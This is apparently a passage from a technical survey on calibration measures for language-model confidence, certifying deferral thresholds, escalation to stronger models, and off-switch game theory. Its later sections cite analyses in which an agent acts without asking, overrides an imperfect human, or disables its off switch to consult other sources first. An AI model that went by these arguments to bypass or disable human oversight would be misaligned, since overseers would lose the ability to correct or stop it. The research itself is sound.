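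Their solution is for the user to round the report to a multiple of $1/m$ and then treat the rounded number as the true probability. In the example, rounding down to a multiple of $1/16$ turns both 0.79 and 0.81 into 0.75. The system then asks about every answer, and its total loss is 100 instead of 180.

Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), includes this rounding:

1. Round each report up or down at random to a neighboring multiple of $1/m$, with chances that leave its average unchanged. With $m=16$, a report of 0.79 becomes 0.8125 with probability 0.64 and 0.75 with probability 0.36.
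2. Compute an approximation to the CDL of the rounded reports, leaving out errors that rounding alone could cause.
3. Repeat for $m=2,4,8$ and so on. For each $m$, take the larger of this loss and $1/m$, and report the smallest of these values.

A coarse grid loses information, and a fine one leaves too few cases at each value. The last step balances these two problems. In the example, it selects $m=16$, and the SCDL is 0.064.

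If the SCDL is at most $\alpha$, a user who rounds to a grid of matching size loses at most $4\alpha$ in any task with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is measured against the best swap of the user's actions in hindsight, such as replacing every "act" with "ask", and excludes the value of information that rounding removed. The estimation error is about $n^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with such a guarantee can be estimated at a faster rate. Even when a system correctly reports 0.5 for fair coin flips, the share of heads in $n$ flips differs from one half by about $1/\sqrt n$, so one of the two bets would have done better in hindsight.

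Always rounding down also preserves both guarantees, but the measure can then change abruptly when a report moves from just below a multiple of $1/m$ to just above it. Random rounding makes this change gradual.

The guarantee can still be too weak to use. An SCDL of 0.064 allows a loss of 0.25, or 1.27 per answer when an error carries a loss of 5, which is more than the loss from asking about everything. Limiting the loss to 0.1 per answer requires an SCDL of at most 0.005. Estimating the SCDL that precisely would take about 40,000 cases, even if we ignore the logarithmic factor and set the constant to 1.

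Bairaktari and colleagues also tested the measures on simulated data. SCDL usually had the smallest standard deviation, but its values were often smaller too, so its relative precision was not always better. They then replaced each report $c$ with $1-c$ and computed the loss of a user who did not round. Cutoff error no longer tracked this loss, while SCDL tracked it moderately well and binned ECE tracked it better.

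The table compares the measures. Its second column gives their values for the system that reports 0.79 and 0.81.

| Measure | Value | Estimation error with $n$ cases | Losses that a small value limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.33 | need not shrink | all |
| Binned ECE | 0.006 or 0.33 | $n^{-1/3}$ with the best number of bins | all, if the user rounds to the bins |
| Lower distance to calibration | at most 0.01 | $n^{-1/2}$ | none directly |
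| Smooth calibration error | 0.009 | $n^{-1/2}$ | none directly |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.168 | $n^{-1/2}$ | those that a different cutoff would avoid |
| CDL | at least 0.32 | need not shrink | all |
| SCDL | 0.064 | $n^{-1/2}$, times a logarithmic factor | all, if the user rounds |

### Scores on an arbitrary scale

All these measures subtract the report from the outcome, so they require reports between 0 and 1. Many uncertainty scores for language models are not limited to that range, and on an arbitrary scale only the order of the cases is meaningful.

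Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, call a score rank-calibrated if higher confidence always goes with higher average accuracy. Let $r(c)$ be the average accuracy at score $c$, and let $c'$ be the score of another randomly chosen case. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is

$$E_c\,\bigl|\,P\bigl(r(c')\ge r(c)\bigr)-P\bigl(c'\ge c\bigr)\bigr| ,$$

the average difference between a case's rank by accuracy and its rank by confidence. Suppose three equally large groups have scores of 100, 60 and 20. If 90, 70 and 40 percent of their answers are right, the RCE is 0. Any increasing rescaling of the scores leaves it at 0. Huang and colleagues prove that when answers are simply right or wrong, an RCE of 0 means that some order-preserving function turns the scores into calibrated probabilities.

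But the scores don't reveal that function. If the same three groups were 50, 30 and 10 percent right, the RCE would also be 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the system should act on the answers scored 100 in the original example but on none in this one. Huang and colleagues prove that RCE and ECE can take any pair of values above 0 and up to 0.5, so neither predicts the other. A person with time to check 30 cases can use a ranking to choose them, but needs labeled cases to find out whether the rest are safe to leave to the system.

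RCE also ignores the size of the differences in accuracy. Groups that are 71, 70 and 69 percent right get a perfect RCE, although the score hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. If the accuracies for scores of 100 and 60 are in the wrong order, the estimated RCE is 1/3 whether they differ by one percentage point or by twenty. An uninformative continuous score has a true RCE of 1/2, but in a sample its bins fall in a random order, so the usual estimate with 20 bins averages about 0.35. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly analyze the estimator's statistical behavior.

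RCE has the advantage of being able to use partial credit for free-text answers, whereas AUROC requires a cutoff for what counts as right. The choice of cutoff can change which score looks best. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to trivia questions, the negative log-probability of the answer looked worse than other scores when the cutoff was below 0.2 and best when it was above 0.8.

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE has a similar name but a different purpose. It sorts the cases by report and multiplies the errors of neighbors:

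$$\text{rankECE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-c_i)(y_{i+1}-c_{i+1}) .$$

Neighboring predictions have nearly the same reported value, so their outcomes are two independent tests of it. The evaluator can multiply the two errors (outcome minus report) and average the products across pairs, without using bins. If a system reports values close to 0.9 and is right 70 percent of the time, the errors average −0.2 and the products average 0.04, the squared gap. If the system is calibrated, the products average zero.

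On average, rankECE never exceeds the squared version of ECE. The two are close when the miscalibration varies regularly with the report, but rankECE can miss errors that alternate between neighboring reports. With 10,000 cases, the estimate is within 0.031 of its expected value with 95 percent confidence. Because rankECE is a squared quantity, this margin corresponds to a gap of 0.175 between confidence and accuracy, so the guarantee is weak for small errors. Although rankECE uses ranks to find neighbors, it also subtracts reports from outcomes, so it does not work for scores on an arbitrary scale.

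### Measures that reward misreporting

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) introduced this requirement, and ECE fails it. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample of 10,000 cases, a forecaster who reports these probabilities has an ECE of about 0.48, while one who always reports 0.5 has an ECE of about 0.004, even though the constant report gives no information about any particular case. A developer who chooses among models by ECE can therefore select a less informative one.

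Binned ECE and smooth calibration error have the same problem. Hartline and colleagues show that, for all measures known before their paper, replacing every report with the average report never raises the error, whatever the outcomes.

Their remedy is the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). The evaluator draws a boundary $b$ at random between 0 and 1 and splits the cases into two bins, one for reports below $b$ and one for reports at or above it. In each bin, the evaluator adds up the errors $c_i-y_i$ and squares the sum. ATB is the total of the two squares divided by $n^2$, averaged over all boundaries.

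To see why honesty is the best policy, take a fixed group of cases with true probabilities $p_i$. The expected squared sum is

$$E\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i (c_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]=\Bigl(\sum_i (c_i-p_i)\Bigr)^2+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) .$$

When reports are honest, the first term on the right is zero. The second term is noise, and its total over both bins does not depend on where the boundary falls, so a forecaster gains nothing by moving cases between bins. The usual squared version of binned ECE, by contrast, divides each bin's squared sum by the bin's size, so its total noise grows with the number of occupied bins, which rewards a forecaster for putting every case in one bin.

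Under ATB, a forecaster no longer gains by hiding information, but the penalty for hiding it is tiny. In the example, the expected ATB is $0.241/n$ for the honest forecaster and $0.250/n$ for the one who always says 0.5. ATB is also not actionable. The system that reports 0.79 and 0.81 has an ATB of 0.0011 on its 100 answers, which is less than the 0.0016 expected by chance for a calibrated system that always reports 0.80.

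The problem is harder when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts 100 fair coin flips, then 100 impossible events, then 100 certain ones. If the coin lands heads 55 times, honest forecasts of 0.5, 0 and 1 give an ECE of 0.017. The forecaster can lower this to 0 by reporting 0.5 for ten of the impossible events, because 55 of the 110 events forecast at 0.5 then happen.

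Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure can be perfectly truthful in this setting if it also separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in large samples. A forecaster can always gain by misreporting after some unlikely sequence of outcomes. They make this gain very small by subtracting an allowance for sampling error from an existing measure, such as smooth calibration error, setting negative results to zero, and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. The ratio of an honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error then approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows.

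## Setting and certifying a deferral threshold

A small calibration error limits what a user can lose by trusting a system's confidence, but the operator still has to choose the confidence threshold above which the system acts. If the confidences are calibrated, the right threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with asking a question. Many operators instead start from a limit on retained risk, the error rate among the cases the system handles alone. They need labeled cases to find a threshold that meets the limit, and some assurance that the threshold will also meet it on new cases.

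The two approaches can give different thresholds. Suppose a system's calibrated confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and an error is five times as bad as a question. The cost rule puts the threshold at 0.8. The cases above it have an average confidence of 0.9, so the retained risk is 10 percent. A 20 percent limit on retained risk would allow a threshold of 0.6. The system would then act on some cases with a 40 percent chance of error, because easier cases bring the average risk down.

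### What recalibration changes

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that recalibrating every confidence $c$ with a strictly increasing function $g$ leaves the available combinations of coverage and retained risk exactly as they were. Take any threshold $\tau$ on the new scale, and let $\tau'$ be the lowest original confidence for which $g(c)\ge\tau$. Then

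$$\{i : g(c_i)\ge\tau\}=\{i : c_i\ge\tau'\},$$

so both thresholds accept the same cases. In the other direction, a threshold $\tau'$ on the old scale accepts the same cases as $g(\tau')$ on the new one. Coverage and retained risk depend only on which cases the system accepts, so neither scale offers a combination that the other lacks.

For example, suppose a system reports 0.95 on 50 answers, 40 of them right, and 0.85 on another 50, 25 of them right. It can act on the first group alone at a retained risk of 20 percent, or on both groups at 35 percent. Recalibration changes the reports to 0.80 and 0.50 but leaves the same two options. A cost-based threshold of 0.75 would accept both groups before recalibration and only the first group afterward. Recalibration therefore lets the operator calculate the threshold from the costs, but it doesn't improve the system's ability to separate right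 answers from wrong ones.

Two common recalibration functions work on the log-odds of the confidence, $\text{logit}(c)=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. With $\sigma$ as the inverse of this function, they are

$$\text{temperature scaling: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{Platt scaling: } \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c)+b\bigr).$$

Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence across one half, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive $T$ leaves them positive. If a model always reports more than 0.5 but is right less than half the time, its average confidence stays above 0.5 at every temperature. ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it stays above 0.5 minus the accuracy. A temperature of 100 turns a confidence of 0.9 into about 0.505. Platt scaling with $a=1$ and $b=-3$ turns it into 0.31, because the added constant can shift all the confidences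 down. The limit applies to a single written number, but if a model gives probabilities for four options, a high enough temperature can push them all close to 0.25.

A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases. Cases on the same step get the same confidence, so the operator can no longer set a threshold between them. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

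### Certifying a limit on retained risk

Suppose an operator fixes a threshold in advance and finds $k$ errors among the $n$ labeled cases that pass it. If these cases are independent draws from the same source as future cases, $k$ has a binomial distribution whose error probability is the true retained risk. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit $U$ is the risk at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only $\delta$:

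$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta .$$

With $\delta=0.05$, the limit falls below the true risk in at most 5 percent of samples.

If there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-U)^n=0.05$. Certifying a risk of at most 5 percent therefore requires $0.95^n\le0.05$. Since $0.95^{58}$ is 0.051 and $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048, it takes 59 cases. A limit of 1 percent takes 299, and each error raises the number of cases required.

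| Errors found | Retained cases needed to certify 5% | Retained cases needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

These counts include only the cases above the threshold. If the system's coverage is 50 percent, the operator has to label about twice as many.

The counts are also too low if the operator tries several thresholds on the same cases and keeps the lowest one that passes, because each threshold could pass by luck. Shen corrects for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates, which keeps the total chance of a false certificate at or below $\delta$. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at a level of 0.0025. If there are no errors among the retained cases, passing at that level takes 117 cases for a 5 percent limit and 597 for a 1 percent limit.

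A method called Learn then Test can avoid this extra requirement. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) describes a procedure in which the operator tests thresholds from highest to lowest, each at the full 0.05 level, and stops at the first failure. Thresholds with too few cases to pass even with no errors don't count as failures. The procedure can select a threshold that is too risky only if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent.

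Brom and Weigang measured how often thresholds chosen without such a safeguard miss the target accuracy. They treated a model's answers to 2,000 requests to a digital assistant as the whole population, then repeatedly drew labeled samples from it and chose a threshold on each sample. In 190 such evaluations, they compared Learn then Test with a simpler rule that takes the lowest threshold at which observed accuracy reaches the target. The simple rule missed the target too often in 147 evaluations, and Learn then Test in none. Because the simple rule picks a threshold where observed accuracy only just reaches the target, the true accuracy is about as likely to be below the target as above it.

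The safeguard can greatly reduce coverage. On Portuguese requests with an accuracy target of 99 percent, the simple rule let Jev, TypeSafe's typed-decision model, handle 848 of every 1,000 requests but missed the target in 39 percent of samples. With Learn then Test, Jev handled 338 and missed the target in 1.4 percent of samples. At a target of 95 percent, coverage hardly differed, with Jev handling 993 requests under the simple rule and 974 under Learn then Test.

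Jev's rounding makes strict limits especially hard to certify. Jev gave a probability of 1.00 to 728 of 1,000 Portuguese answers, and 4 of these were wrong. By the formula above, that certifies a risk of about 1.3 percent, and no higher threshold can exclude those errors. Certification can also force a weaker system to defer every request. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), Learn then Test with a 5 percent limit let Jev handle 52.8 percent of the requests in one collection. On another task, it left most of the models tested with no coverage.

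### Eleven small language models

Shen tested certification on 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a confidence from 0 to 100. One task was school science (ARC-Challenge), and the other was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Shen used 200 questions from each task for recalibration and certification, then tested on another 1,271 science questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the right one always came first in the original data, so a model that always chose the first letter would have had a perfect score.

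The models' median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in all 22 combinations of model and task, although accuracy ranged from 22 to 92 percent. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to their consistently high confidence. Platt scaling lowered the ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations, to as low as 0.015. As the proof predicts, temperature scaling failed for models that were mostly wrong. Gemma3-1B had an ECE of 0.687 on science questions before recalibration, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. In eight combinations the best temperature was at the upper end of the search range, and in five of these the ECE was within one percentage point of the theoretical minimum.

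Good calibration rarely led to a certificate. With a 20 percent limit on retained risk, only three combinations had a threshold that passed.

| Model and task | Error rate on all test questions | Coverage at the certified threshold | Retained risk on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

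Confidence contributed little to the two science results, because both models would have met the limit by answering everything. Deferral brought the error rate below 20 percent only on TruthfulQA, where the certified threshold was 0.702. A written confidence of 1.00 became 0.94 after Platt scaling, so the model answered. On a legal question about domestic violence, 0.90 became 0.696, so the model deferred, and the answer it withheld was wrong. Across all combinations, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, so no threshold could separate correct answers from wrong ones well.

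No combination passed at a limit of 10 percent, partly because there were too few labels. If the threshold is fixed in advance and all 200 calibration questions pass it, a model can make at most 12 errors and still be certified. With 20 candidate thresholds and Shen's correction, the maximum is 8. The best model's error rate was 8.2 percent, or about 16 errors in 200 questions. Certifying a model with that error rate at 10 percent would take roughly 2,000 labels. A failure to certify therefore doesn't prove that a system is too risky. For example, Gemma3-12B was not certified at 20 percent on science questions, although its error rate on the test was only 10.8 percent.

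These models are all small and far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, so we cannot use their results to predict how often a certificate for a stronger system would succeed. The proofs and label counts do not depend on model size.

### Moving a threshold to other data

A certificate assumes that new cases resemble the labeled ones. Shen used science questions to choose thresholds for five models under a 20 percent limit, then applied the same thresholds to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating each task with its own temperature cut the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but its coverage fell from 99 to 35 percent. After recalibration, Gemma3-4B accepted no questions, and Llama3.1-8B was still about 30 points over the limit. Llama3.1-8B's confidence ranked TruthfulQA answers almost at random, so no rescaling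 could have helped.

Stronger systems have the same problem. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on English requests, with a target of 95 percent accuracy, and the threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Thresholds they had set on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors. How much the inputs can change before a threshold fails depends on its slack, the amount by which accuracy on accepted cases exceeds the target. A threshold that yields 96 percent accuracy against a target of 95 fails if a change in the inputs lowers accuracy by more than one point.

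A certified threshold can fail on new cases even when they look similar to the ones used to set it. When Brom and Weigang tested certified thresholds on two new sets of about 3,000 requests, the thresholds met their targets in four of six tests. Learn then Test was among the methods that failed. An operator should therefore keep labeling a random sample of accepted cases after deployment, because reviewing only the deferred cases doesn't reveal how often the system is wrong on the ones it accepts.

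### Escalating to a stronger model

Many systems defer first to a larger model rather than a person. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Jev decide which of two responses to a prompt was better and escalated uncertain pairs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labeled pairs and fixed it before testing on another 1,610. Jev escalated 31.5 percent of the test pairs, including 85 percent of those it got wrong. The combined system was right on 93.4 percent of pairs at 41 percent of GPT-6's fee, while GPT-6 alone was right on 92.5 percent.

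Such a system can beat the stronger model only if the cheaper model is right more often than the stronger one on the cases it doesn't defer. This was true on ordinary preference questions but not on JudgeBench, a set of harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, the same selection rule gave a threshold of 0.7. The rule was meant to limit the loss of accuracy relative to the stronger model to 2 points, but on JudgeBench the combined system lost 4.8. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench.

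Li and colleagues then replaced the observed loss with a cautious estimate. For each labeled case, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only the stronger model is right, and 0 otherwise. With $\bar d$ as the average and $s$ as the standard deviation, the threshold has to satisfy

$$\bar d-1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\ge-0.02 .$$

In simulations with about 100 labels, this reduced the chance of losing more than 2 points from about 45 percent to about 5 percent. But the certificate is not exact. If none of 100 cases shows a difference, $s$ is zero and the threshold passes, although a true loss of nearly 3 points would produce such a sample 5 percent of the time.

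In a live test on two new collections where Jev was weak, the cautious rule gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, based on 100 labels from each collection, and escalated 74 percent of 570 new pairs. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for Jev alone, but saved only a quarter of the fee. No threshold helps where confidence carries no information. When Jev judged answers without a reference text, its average confidence was 0.91, but its AUROC was 0.498.

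Escalation also achieves little if both models make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with cheaper language models that graded texts against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96 percent of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50 percent expected if errors were independent. Combining Jev with one of them gained at most 2.7 points over the best single model, even with the best possible thresholds. Part of the overlap may come from unstated conventions among the human graders, which would make all the models look wrong in the same way. On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors.

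Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, audited 28 studies from the first nine days after Jev's release. They could determine how the deferral threshold was set in seven of the studies, and all seven had fixed it in advance or fitted it on separate data. This is good practice but does not ensure that a threshold will hold on other data. Calibration varied by workload. In one study of failures by AI systems, Jev's ECE was 0.047 on the pooled benchmarks, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168. A threshold that works on the pooled data may therefore fail on the individual benchmarks.

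### Comparing the system with the person on the same case

If a person can err, the deferral threshold depends on that person's chance of being right on the particular case. When asking the person is free, a system should defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than it is. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines how precisely the system has to know the person's chance of being right in this setting. Using the person's average accuracy instead can be badly misleading.

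| Kind of case | System right | Person right |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Unusual | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The person is right on 72.5 percent of cases overall. A system that uses this figure as its threshold acts on the routine cases and defers the unusual ones, and the team gets 140 of 200 right. The system alone would get 150 right, and the person alone 145. If the threshold is replaced by a comparison of the person and the system on each kind of case, the system defers the routine cases and acts on the unusual ones, and the team gets 155 right.

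The estimate of 72.5 percent is perfectly calibrated over the 200 cases, but it is too coarse. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that calibrated estimates of the person's accuracy lead to the best decisions exactly when they separate the cases where the person is better from those where the system is better. The estimates can otherwise be coarse, because the remaining errors don't change any decision. Developers usually have to estimate the person's accuracy from past answers, and some estimators return values above one.

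People may also have information that the system lacks. Suppose a system is right on 85 percent of a group of patients with similar records. A doctor who has treated half of them for years is right on 99 percent of those and 61 percent of the others. The records don't distinguish the two halves, so the system compares its 85 percent with the doctor's average of 80 percent and never defers. The team's accuracy is 85 percent, although deferring on the doctor's long-standing patients would raise it to 92 percent. Nalisnick and colleagues show that no deferral rule based on the records alone can close this gap. In this example, adding which patients the doctor knows to the system's inputs would close it.

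Inaccurate probabilities also weaken a threshold on the system's own confidence. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, recounts an argument by Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri that such thresholds are generally not optimal unless the classifier is the best possible. They instead train a second model to decide when to defer. It can learn, for instance, that the first model is often wrong about one kind of case despite high confidence.

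### When people can't check every deferred case

A certified threshold may defer more cases than people can review. Qwen2.5-14B's certificate on TruthfulQA requires deferring 56 percent of the questions. If people can answer only 30 percent, the other 26 percent must wait or go unanswered, because letting the system answer them would void the certificate. The share of cases that needs review can also vary widely within one system. In a study of crash reports that Tang and Zheng describe, people had to review 0.8 percent of the flagged records to reach 90 percent precision overall, but up to 72 percent for some individual variables.

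When the number of reviews is fixed, people should review the cases where they improve accuracy most, which are not always the cases where the system is least confident. If the system has a 30 percent chance of being right on a case and the person has a 40 percent chance, a review raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points. If those chances are 60 and 95 percent, a review raises it by 35 points.

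If deferred cases join a queue, each one also delays others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this delay in the cost of asking. In their experiments an error costs 1, a question 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the experts finish a case in 35 percent of rounds. Without any waiting, the system should defer when its chance of being right is below 0.75. In the final round, with $b$ cases already in the queue, their cost model gives a threshold of

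$$1-0.25-0.03\left(\frac{b+1}{0.35}-1\right).$$

The threshold is 0.69 for an empty queue, 0.44 with three cases waiting and 0.09 with seven. A single fixed threshold would defer too much when the experts are busy or too little when they are free.

The queue also determines what the system can learn about its own accuracy, because in this setting it learns whether an answer was right only after an expert reviews it. If the first few reviewed answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a system that relies on the observed average may start accepting answers at that level without review and never receive the labels that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues instead use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy at each level, so the system keeps deferring until it has enough evidence.

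In one test, two small Qwen models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as their confidence. On medical exam questions, even unanimous answers were right only 79 percent of the time for the larger model and 68 percent for the smaller one. Treating the share as a calibrated probability led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. On mathematics problems, where the share was more informative, the difference was much smaller. These experiments assume that the experts are always right. If the experts can err, the system also has to learn their accuracy on each kind of case, and the experts' answers can't serve as the labels.

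## Deferring on approximate estimates of harm and value

Certifying a threshold requires labeled cases, and some harms are too rare or too severe for enough cases to be collected. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an action causes harm less than once in 100,000 trials takes about 300,000 trials without harm, and every trial risks the harm. Without enough cases, a system has to rely on its belief about whether the action is harmful or unwanted, which it can usually only approximate.

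### The value of waiting for a human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this decision as a game between an AI agent and a human. The agent is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can act at once, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. The agent's goal is the best result for the human.

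A rational human allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so waiting yields the larger of $U$ and 0. Without asking, the best the agent can expect is the larger of $E[U]$ and 0. The gain from waiting is therefore

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0) .$$

The gain is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and at least 0, so its mean is at least $E[U]$ and at least 0. It is positive whenever the agent gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. If $E[U]$ is positive, the gain is the average harm the human prevents. As in the cost-based deferral rule, the agent should ask when this harm exceeds the cost of asking.

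For a normal belief with mean $\mu\ge0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is

$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\mu\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The table uses a mean of 1 and a cost of 0.1 for asking.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking | Gain minus cost |
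|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.096 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | −0.017 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 0.296 |

Suppose the correct standard deviation is 2, but an approximation gives 0.5 with the right mean. The agent then acts without asking and loses about 0.30 per decision on average. Overstating the standard deviation instead leads it to ask unnecessarily, which loses slightly less than 0.1. If the human never errs, the loss from overstating is at most the penalty for asking a question, while the loss from understating has no such limit.

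Truncated inference tends to understate the gain. Suppose an agent draws a few values of $U$ from its belief and puts the sample averages into the formula. On average, the first term is right but the second is too high, because taking the maximum with 0 keeps upward errors in the sample mean and cuts off some downward ones. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, the estimated gain averages 0 with one draw, 0.20 with two and 0.34 with five, compared with the correct 0.40.

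In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) tested approximations in an agent that learns what a human wants from 30 noisy choices. Over 1,000 simulations, an agent that used only the single most probable set of preferences never deferred. Three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty, from a normal approximation that takes little compute to a sampling method that takes much more, led to similar decisions. In this test, a rough estimate of uncertainty was therefore much better than none. But the simulated preferences came from the same family of models that the agent assumed, and they counted decisions without measuring losses from rare, severe mistakes.

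Making an agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who chooses how much an agent trusts a customer's noisy statement of what an action is worth. The average value was highest when the agent's standard deviation matched that of the correct posterior. An agent that was too uncertain made poor use of the customer's statement and proposed the wrong actions, and the loss grew faster when it had more actions to choose from.

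### Humans who make mistakes

A human who sometimes errs makes waiting less valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$. For a normal belief, they prove that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override}) ,$$

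where an override means that the human reverses what the agent would have done alone. The first term is large if the human's approval responds strongly to the action's value. The second is what overrides would cost if they were random.

Suppose the human judges $U$ with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 2. The human then blocks an action worth 1 about 31 percent of the time. If the agent's belief about $U$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, this error reduces the gain from asking from 0.40 to 0.17. If the belief has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the gain is −0.27. An agent that understates its uncertainty this much will therefore not ask, even when asking carries no penalty.

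Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that normal beliefs and smooth error curves are often unrealistic. Their version allows any belief and any pattern of human error. Waiting is better than acting when

$$P(U<0)\,r^-\,|e^-| > P(U\ge0)\,(1-r^+)\,e^+ .$$

Here $e^+$ and $e^-$ are the average values of good and bad actions, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the human's chances of judging each kind correctly. The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost when the human blocks good actions. (The paper's main theorem misprints one of these probabilities, but its proof has the right one.)

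This form suits rare harms. Suppose an action usually produces a benefit of 1 but has a 1 percent chance of causing a harm of 50. The human blocks 90 percent of bad actions and 5 percent of good ones. Asking the human first prevents an average harm of 0.45 and loses an average benefit of 0.05, so the agent should ask. If the agent instead estimates the chance of harm at 0.1 percent, it calculates that asking would prevent a harm of only 0.045, slightly less than the benefit lost, and it acts without asking. Distinguishing a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance takes hundreds of observations, which may not exist.

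According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that an agent with a good model of an imperfect human's preferences can do better than one that always obeys. The argument depends on the model being good, and an overconfident agent will wrongly conclude that its model is good enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an agent with other sources of information about the human's preferences may disable its off switch, consult those sources and only then decide.

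### Humans who see less than the agent

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

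| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, since the human then knows that any code the agent asks about is new. The best policy for the pair therefore has the agent run old code without permission, even though that code has a negative value on half of the machines.

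Giving the human more information can make the agent ask less often. In a variant with three versions, the agent should always ask if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the agent should act alone on one of the two code types, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss, but an agent with a limited channel may defer less. An operator who wants an agent to defer should therefore have it send its evidence along with the question.

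A question is also useless if the human won't examine the case. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a human who uses prior beliefs to decide whether to check. Suppose an action is worth 1 in normal conditions and −9 in dangerous ones, and checking lowers the payoff by 1. The human will check only if the prior probability of danger exceeds 20 percent. Below that, an agent that is penalized for each question has no reason to ask, even if it has observed the danger.

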